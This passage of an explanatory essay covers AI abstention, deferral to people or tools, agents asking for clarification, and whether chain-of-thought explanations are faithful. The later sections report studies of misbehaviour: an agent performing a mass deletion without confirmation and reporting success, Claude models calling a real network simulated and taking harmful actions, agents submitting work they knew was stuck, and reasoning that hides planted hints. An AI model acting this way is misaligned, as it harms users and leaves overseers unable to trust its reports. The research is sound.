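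Repeating the test matters less, since the net scores barely moved when Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times on a sample of models. But developers' own figures can shift by more than the differences they advertise. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for Astra and changed the figure within about an hour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The company told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. A change of that size could double a rate of 4%, though it would hardly matter for a model with a rate of 57%.

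Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index can also lower a model's score when the model learns a fact. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions gets 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points from the two. If it learns the answer to one of the nine questions it had declined, it gets 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0 points. The total falls because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right, a fault the net score doesn't have.

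Other tests barely penalise guessing. SimpleQA Verified, which Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google released in 2025, is a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions attempted. If a model gets a share c of all questions right and attempts a share a, this simplifies to

F1 = 2c/(1 + a).

On the original SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's F1 works out at 23% when it was free to decline and 22% when it was told to guess, whereas its net score would have fallen from −5 to −55. Answering one more question raises F1 whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, so at 23% even a guess with a 12% chance of being right raises it. A model that answers nearly everything can therefore have much the same F1 as one that often declines, even if it makes almost four times as many errors.

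### Questions that have no answer

Every AA-Omniscience question has a known answer, so a model should abstain only when it doesn't know that answer. AbstentionBench covers the other reasons to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets, which include questions with false premises and questions about matters of opinion. They made some of the questions by deleting necessary information from mathematics and science problems. A model that can do the arithmetic correctly can still fail these questions if it makes up the missing number.

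The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without that training. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

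The training itself is a likely explanation. Its problems almost always have an answer that a program can check, so the model never earns a reward for noticing that a problem can't be solved. When Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with a right-or-wrong reward, it stopped abstaining altogether.

The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning need not have this effect. Arora and colleagues raised a small reasoning model's score on AbstentionBench by rewarding it for falling back safely, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% rate shows that a current frontier model can decline most of the factual questions it would otherwise miss. That rate doesn't show whether Carbon would also notice that a dosage question leaves out the dog's weight, since recognising that a question is incomplete may require a different ability from recognising that an obscure fact is unknown.

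### Which weaknesses have faded?

Findings about language models go out of date at very different speeds. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague selected 50 widely cited behaviours described between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the prompts from the original papers to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in the newer models, after about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 article on the Russian site TechInsider. Overlong reasoning about simple arithmetic lasted six weeks after it was described, while one racial stereotype persisted for more than three years.

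The newest models have almost stopped inventing references. This is evidence against the view that next-token prediction makes such errors unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that models have learned to abstain, because they may invent fewer references simply by having learned more real ones.

Reusing the original prompts makes the comparison over time fair, but it may also make newer models look better than they are. Developers know these examples well, and a model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may have seen that question in training. The study is therefore better evidence that models have stopped making particular errors than that they have overcome the underlying weakness.

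Three weaknesses had grown worse, including *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. This could matter a good deal for abstention, because a model inclined to agree is less likely to object when a question rests on a false assumption, such as that Einstein won a second Nobel Prize. So a model could become better at admitting that it doesn't know a fact while becoming worse at telling users that their question is mistaken.

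### Beyond short factual questions

Abstention is easy to count on short questions because they allow only a few outcomes. In a long answer, a model can be reliable on some facts and not others. If it leaves a birthday out of a biography because it is uncertain, the reader sees no abstention, and a grader can't tell whether it omitted the date out of caution or because the date seemed unimportant. If it gives the wrong date, the error may appear among thirty correct statements. A hallucination rate for short answers doesn't measure how often either happens.

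Missing documents are another common case. A user may ask for a summary of a contract when the upload has failed, so the model receives only the file name. The model should say that the contract didn't arrive, and factual knowledge doesn't help it do so. Tests of document reading usually supply the documents properly. In one such test, Artificial Analysis tells the model at which page the images stop if they don't all fit into the prompt, but a user whose upload fails gives no such warning.

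Agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, have more ways to go wrong and fewer natural points at which to stop. In two of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis gives agents a tool for abandoning a task and a field for the reason. The instructions restrict the tool to tasks that can't be completed, for example because a required file is missing, and add "Do not use it to escape difficulty." The agent can't ask the user questions, and must make reasonable assumptions and record them. An agent that rarely abandons tasks under these rules may just be following instructions, so the results wouldn't reliably show how it behaves when it is free to stop or ask.

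Scoring whole tasks can also bring back the incentive to guess. In a test with 120 legal tasks, an agent gets no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Leaving out a required fact also fails the task, so an agent that lacks the fact loses nothing by inventing it, and gains if the guess is right.

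## When should a model hand a question to a person or a tool?

A model that lacks a fact can ask a person, a search engine or a larger model that may have it, instead of inventing an answer or giving up. Deciding whether to abstain requires only an estimate of the model's own chance of being right, but deciding whether to defer also requires estimates of how well the recipient would answer that particular question and how much time or money asking would take.

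### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a rejected case usually goes to someone who has to decide it and who is better at some cases than others. They proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the model to minimise the errors of the whole system, including the recipient's. Abstaining is the special case in which the recipient's expected loss is the same on every question.

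Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the joint loss for a predictor h and a deferral rule r, where r(x) is 1 if question x goes to the expert and 0 if the model answers it:

L(h, r) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1}].

Here y is the right answer, m is the expert's answer, ℓ and ℓ_exp are the costs of relying on the model and on the expert, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If any error costs 1 and asking adds c, the best rule is to defer whenever

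P(model right | x) ≤ P(expert right | x) − c.

Suppose the model is right with probability 0.70 and the expert with probability 0.80, and that an error adds 1 to the loss and consulting the expert adds 0.05. The expected loss is 0.30 if the model answers and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 if it defers, so it should defer. If consulting the expert added more than 0.10, the model should answer, even though the expert is more accurate.

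An expert's average accuracy can mislead, because the expert may be worse than the model on some kinds of cases. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right on 75% of 80 ordinary cases and the doctor on 90%. On 20 cases without pigment, the model is right 50% of the time and the doctor 40%. Across all 100 cases, the doctor is still more accurate, at 80% compared with the model's 70%.

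| Policy | Errors | Cost of asking | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Doctor decides everything | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Model passes on the 20 cases it finds hard | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Model passes on the 80 ordinary cases | 18 | 4 | 22 |

The best policy here is for the model to hand over the cases it is most sure of. Handing over the cases it is least sure of is worse than never asking.

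A developer could train the model alone, estimate how often each party is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this wastes a model of limited capacity, which will try to fit all the cases, including those the expert would handle anyway. They train the predictor and the deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer, with the loss

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer).

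The second term rewards deferring only on training examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with this loss reproduces the optimal rule. In the example above, leaving out the cost of asking, p(defer) would settle at 0.80/1.80 = 0.44 and the probability of the model's best answer at 0.70/1.80 = 0.39, so the system would defer. The guarantee is weaker for less flexible models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which extends the theory to several experts, notes that training with such losses can fail to find a perfect combination of predictor and deferral rule even when the model could represent one.

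### Cascades of models

This theory assumes a fixed list of answers and a single handover. But a language model writes open-ended text, so someone has to judge whether an answer is right before anyone can estimate either probability. The person or tool may also supply missing information instead of a final answer, and the model then continues.

The closest match to the theory is a *cascade*, in which a small model tries each question and passes the hard ones to a larger model. If the small model costs 1 unit per question, the larger one costs 10, and the small model passes on a share d, the average cost is 1 + 10d. The cascade is cheaper than using the larger model for every question only if d is below 90%.

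Davidov and colleagues' method for stopping a failing chain of thought could improve on this, because the small model would not have to finish a solution before passing the problem on. When their system stopped 90% of solutions, it saved 92% to 95% as much computation as stopping them before the first token would have. At the prices above, that would cut the small model's cost from 1 unit to about 0.15, and the total from 10 units to about 9.2.

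They use one fixed value for the fallback, though, whether it is an expert or a stronger model. Problems that a small model can't solve are probably harder than average for a large one too. If so, a fixed value would overstate how much the larger model helps on the problems it receives, as with the doctor and the unpigmented melanomas.

### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user has the information an agent needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for it. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied the missing detail only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

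| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the weakness, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If a model had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, but it is still low.

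Asking every question at the start wouldn't help much. Without access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps, because most of them become visible only once the work is under way. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often detected it, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work anyway.

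Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask questions. They gave it 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap, took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of gaps found. Ignoring the final reward, asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, which suggests that it had learned more than a list of things to ask about databases, though each test used only 30 tasks.

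Trinh and colleagues attribute agents' poor question-asking to the models, but they ran every model in the same *harness*, the software that supplies an agent with context and tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in four harnesses, over 20,160 runs. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, mainly because of the fourth harness.

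The agents received no reply to their questions. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the same task when given full instructions.

| Instructions | Task completed | Constraints obeyed | Both | Estimated gain from replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
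| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 |

A missing goal stops the work and gives the agent a reason to ask, but an agent can keep working under an unclear constraint, and it usually finishes the task and breaks the rule. The last row is harsh because it counts violations of rules that the instructions never mentioned, which a careful person might also have broken. The row for ambiguous constraints is better evidence of poor judgement because the agent had some sign that a limit existed.

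Telling an agent to ask questions has had little effect in small open models. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) found that such prompts changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per task. Stating the user's rule worked far better. In tests where an agent had to cancel a subscription and the company offered a discount or a pause, the agent accepted an offer in 168 of 1,343 attempts, but never when the user had ruled out such offers in advance.

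In an Anthropic study of ordinary use, cited by the software vendor Cosmic, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. These rates don't show whether Claude's questions were necessary or whether it failed to ask when it should have.

### Searching and checking

The same rule applies when the recipient is a search engine. If a search carries a penalty of 0.02, the model should answer from memory when searching would raise the chance of a right answer only from 0.97 to 0.98, but search when it would raise the chance from 0.40 to 0.85. Yona and colleagues therefore want a model's uncertainty to control when it searches and how much weight it gives to what it finds. They think today's search agents lack this control and use tools too much.

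Agents in AM-Bench probably wasted tokens on searching. When the context was missing or ambiguous, they used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, but still succeeded only about 24% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents spent the tokens locating and comparing possible data sources. A model's overall confidence can't prevent this, because low confidence doesn't show whether the answer is in a file or known only to the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the agent report several uncertainty scores at each step.

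Agents also fail to check for relevant information when they should. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents about to make an irreversible change to a record when a second record also matched the request. The newest models looked for another match only when a tool's output indicated that there was one. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), some models inspected the evidence almost by default, while others often skipped it. Most models that inspected it then acted sensibly. When the evidence called for a halt, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 always made the right choice, GPT-5.5 did so 94% of the time and o3 88%. These models seem to be worse at deciding to check than at acting on what they find.

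### Stopping before an irreversible action

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction that began with limited archiving and escalated to a mass deletion. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another case, models stopped only because the test environment blocked them. Anyone who simply counted unfinished actions would have mistaken these stops for caution.

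One remedy is to ask the agent itself at the last moment. *SEAM* (2026) recreated the exact state of computer-operating agents on the page before a final confirmation and asked them whether to submit or stop. This cut harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3. Harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but barely changed when the agent had read it in an email several steps earlier. Developers could therefore help by repeating the decisive facts on the confirmation page.

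When a model asks the user a question, the answer has to be able to settle the matter. If two customers share a name, either would answer yes to "Shall I go ahead?", so the answer doesn't identify the right record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that listing both records made agents act less often, but it also showed the agents another customer's details. Alternatively, the server could check a detail that the user supplied, such as the street. Agents then completed almost as many tasks for truthful users who knew the detail as they did when only one customer matched.

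A model can also explain away evidence that should make it stop. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in cybersecurity tests where the prompts told Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each of the same tool outputs alone, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. Clearer evidence made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

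Two other models responded to different evidence. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It stopped when it discovered that the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so.

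In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A confidence threshold gives little protection here, as with any confident error. An agent also needs a way to hand the task back. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 continued after it could not abort the exercise.

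### How good is the person who receives the question?

The deferral rule treats the expert's chance of being right as fixed, but that chance can fall once the expert sees the model's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible way to save effort.

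In one experiment, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for its advice declined 3%. Across the later experiments, among participants who earned nothing for accuracy, access to the advice lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the advice raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Since the group with AI gave fewer right answers, the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses.

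Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, researchers paid participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and reminded them of this at every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%, but those without it declined 41%. Under this payment scheme, participants without AI lost about half a cent per question and participants with AI lost about six cents. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

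These figures don't measure the harm done by ordinary chatbots, because the advice was wrong by design. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

People can also make too little use of advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports that participants improved after taking advice, but less than they could have, because they paid too little attention to what each adviser was like. Deferring too much and deferring too little may both come from failing to judge the adviser, which leads people to follow a fluent but unreliable one and neglect a cautious but accurate one.

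Deferring to an expert can become worse than letting the model answer if the expert relies too much on the model's draft. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Suppose the expert from the first example, who is right 80% of the time alone, sees a draft that is right 70% of the time and follows it at those rates. The expert then gets at most 0.70 × 0.927 + 0.30 × 0.202 = 0.71 of the questions right. Subtracting 0.05 for asking leaves 0.66, which is below the model's 0.70 without asking. Experts may resist bad advice better than these participants did, but a developer would have to measure that.

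A system that defers should first send the person the question and the relevant evidence, and show the model's answer only after the person has given their own. The developer should estimate the person's accuracy under the screen, workload and time limit that will apply in practice. The person also needs a way to say "I don't know", and the system needs somewhere to send the question when they do.

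## Are the reasons a model gives the ones behind its answer?

People checking a model's answer often ask for its reasons. Those reasons can persuade the reader, support the answer with evidence, or describe what actually produced it, and they can do one of these without doing the others. Suppose a model picks option B on a chemistry question because the prompt mentions that a professor favours B, then writes a chemical argument for B. The argument may be convincing, and even correct, but it isn't why the model picked B.

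Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. A faithful explanation would let a reader see when an answer rests on a guess or on somebody's suggestion, and trust that answer less.

### Planted hints

Researchers usually test a model's explanation by adding something to the prompt that could sway the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as example questions in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations never mentioned it.

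In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint attached. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

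Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a supposed answer key.
3. If it switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the chain of thought acknowledges relying on the hint.

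Hints changed 10,276 answers, and Sonnet classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table covers eight of the models. The second column instead uses a keyword search, with three other models voting on unclear cases. The last two columns show how often words linked to the hint appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer.

| Model | Acknowledged (Sonnet) | Acknowledged (second method) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
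|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

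The percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Changing it moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh of the 12 models to first. DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Nobody checked these judgements against human labels, so the table is better evidence that omissions are common than of their exact rate.

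How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from unauthorised access to an answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those claiming that the model had chosen the same answer before. The lower rates are more worrying for everyday use, because users state their own opinions far more often than they leak answer keys.

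Users often read only the final answer, which mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A model trained to give short final answers might also leave it out for brevity, but either way the user doesn't learn about the hint. The newest commercial models still follow some planted hints. Outsiders usually see only a summary of the models' reasoning, so they can't tell whether the model or the summary left something out.

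### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a cause and still reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A chain of thought is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer, and *complete* if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer; hint tests measure only completeness.

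To test whether the reasoning mattered, Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and swapped them between prompts. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning),

where the model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. Suppose p starts at 10%. If adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 35%, the direct effect is 25 points. If removing the hint but supplying the new reasoning gives 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

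When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint biased the reasoning, which then influenced the answer. Such a chain of thought isn't just a justification added afterwards, but the reader still doesn't learn from it why the reasoning is biased.

Their other argument, that single explanations are merely compressed, is weaker. They base it on sampling 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B, where the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But if each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the result would be about the same (1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%). In that case, a user who reads one explanation would still miss the professor's influence 87% of the time. Extra samples barely helped the small models when the hints were metadata or visual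 marks.

### When a model needs its chain of thought

A model can use a professor's opinion given in the prompt without writing anything down, because the opinion requires no reasoning to obtain. If a problem is too hard to solve in a single pass through the network, the model has to write out intermediate results, so the text should reveal more about how it reached the answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. Models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger models produced less faithful reasoning, perhaps because they could solve more of the problem without writing out the steps.

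Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took a correct solution, altered one step (changing a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge exams and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy was 86.5% on the school mathematics and 57.9% on the hard reasoning tasks. Part of the rise in wrong answers could come from using different types of alteration on different tasks, but the pattern holds when the type of alteration is the same. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on hard multi-step arithmetic.

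This test shows whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether they describe the computation inside the network. A model that ignores a planted error in an easy sum has done something useful, even though it didn't need its written reasoning.

The most direct evidence comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others took several steps to decode. Of the 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for decoding it.

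That result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, then works through to 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model writes out all the steps, although the stated source is false. Under a stricter definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

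A second model that read only the problem and the response detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. That is useful for monitoring, but most flags would be false alarms if clue use were rare. If one solution in 100 used a clue, only about a fifth of the flagged solutions would have used one.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that misleading reasoning occurs but is rare on ordinary prompts with nothing planted in them, and concluded that a chain of thought is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

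These results give little reassurance about questions on obscure facts. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so it doesn't need a chain of thought to produce one, and whatever it writes about the date may have no bearing on its choice. Researchers sometimes overlook this limit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about 22% relied on it as a true record of the model's reasoning.

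### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at roughly 92. Another computed the last digit, which must be 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

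Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing arithmetic. Nothing in that training would make its explanations match its method. A model's explanation of why it abstained may likewise not match what caused it to abstain. Haiku's reply that it could find no record of Michael Batkin came from the "can't answer" circuit, although it sounds like the result of a search.

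The researchers found worse cases in harder problems. When Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number, its written explanation included a calculation of which they could find no trace inside the network. When the user suggested a final answer of 4 to a problem whose last step was multiplying the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. For the square root of 0.64, its written steps did match what they saw inside the network. Their method captures only a fraction of the computation, so it may have missed the calculation in the first example. The evidence for the backwards reasoning is stronger because they confirmed it by suppressing the features involved.

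### Can a model report its own internal states?

Liu and colleagues point out that simply asking models about their beliefs and goals is an attractive alternative to analysing their internals. This works only if the reports depend on those internals. Even an accurate report might not, because a model could describe itself correctly just by repeating descriptions of language models from its training text.

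*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for a model's report on its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change when the state changes. The model must not infer the state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also draw on a representation of the state, rather than turn the state directly into words.

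Researchers can test this with *concept injection*, in which they steer a model with the activation pattern for a concept and ask whether it notices anything unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an example in which the pattern for text in capital letters could lead a model to report an "overly intense, high-volume concept". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can answer such questions accurately in some circumstances, but warns that they often make up claims about their mental states.

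An injected pattern might make related words more likely without any self-report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses part of this worry by injecting a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removing it before asking the model about it. The written conversation is the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's response still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. This shows that the injection affected the later response, but not that the model has a general capacity to monitor its internal states.

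When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, however, their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Some researchers have found that models trained to describe their own activations do so better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model has this advantage simply because it already works in its own internal format.

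*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the sharpest gap between a model's internal state and what the model says about it. Its experiments injected a "pain" pattern that changed a model's behaviour and could still be read at the point where the answer formed. The model could be trained to name the state with no errors, but without that training, no form of questioning produced more reports of it than matched controls did, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. Training can therefore connect a state to a report of it, at least when researchers know how to label the state.

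### Training models to confess

Confession training tries to connect what a model says about its misbehaviour to what it actually did. It rewards the model for honestly reporting what it did wrong, separately from its answer. According to Yona and colleagues, Joglekar and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can learn to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability doesn't transfer to hallucinations.

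Yona and colleagues attribute the failure to a model's inability to report an error it doesn't represent internally. This is clearly at least partly right. If an agent deletes a file after a user tells it not to, both the instruction and the deletion are in the text it is working from. When a model invents a birthday, the text contains no such record of the error, so the model would need some other sign that the date is wrong.

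But models often have some sign that an answer may be wrong, such as the disagreement among the three dates for Kalai's birthday. A model can say that its date was a guess without knowing the right one. The failure to transfer might therefore come from training a model to confess wrongdoing, when here it would be more useful to admit doubt. An experiment that rewarded honest reports of guessing could distinguish between the two explanations.

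### People misexplain themselves too

People can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

Surgeons treated some people's epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and these people are known as split-brain patients. In a well-known case, researchers showed a snow scene to the right half of one patient's brain and a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half had no information about the snow, and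 he gave a sensible reason based on the claw.

If a model gives a wrong account of how it added two numbers, that doesn't show that it can't add or that it is lying. Similarly, the shoppers' answers don't show that they couldn't choose stockings.

The comparison with people only partly excuses models, though. The shoppers missed a subtle influence, whereas Haiku reported a calculation that it apparently never did. The shoppers would have known whether they had used a calculator. Human biases also vary from person to person, while one model may give millions of users answers with the same unreported bias. And when the stakes are high, people usually want more than someone's own account. Courts ask for evidence beyond what a witness says about their own motives, and a bank that turns down a loan may have to show that it applied its rules.

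### When a valid argument is enough

The schoolbook method is a false description of how Haiku added 36 and 59, but it still proves that the answer is 95, and anyone can check the steps without knowing what happened inside the network. A faithful explanation may give the reader little reason to believe the answer, as when a model accurately reports, "I chose B because the professor did."

A valid argument can justify a model's answer without being faithful to how the model reached it, as long as the reader can check every premise and step and nothing left out could overturn the conclusion. Mathematical proofs meet this standard, as do calculations from figures the reader supplied.

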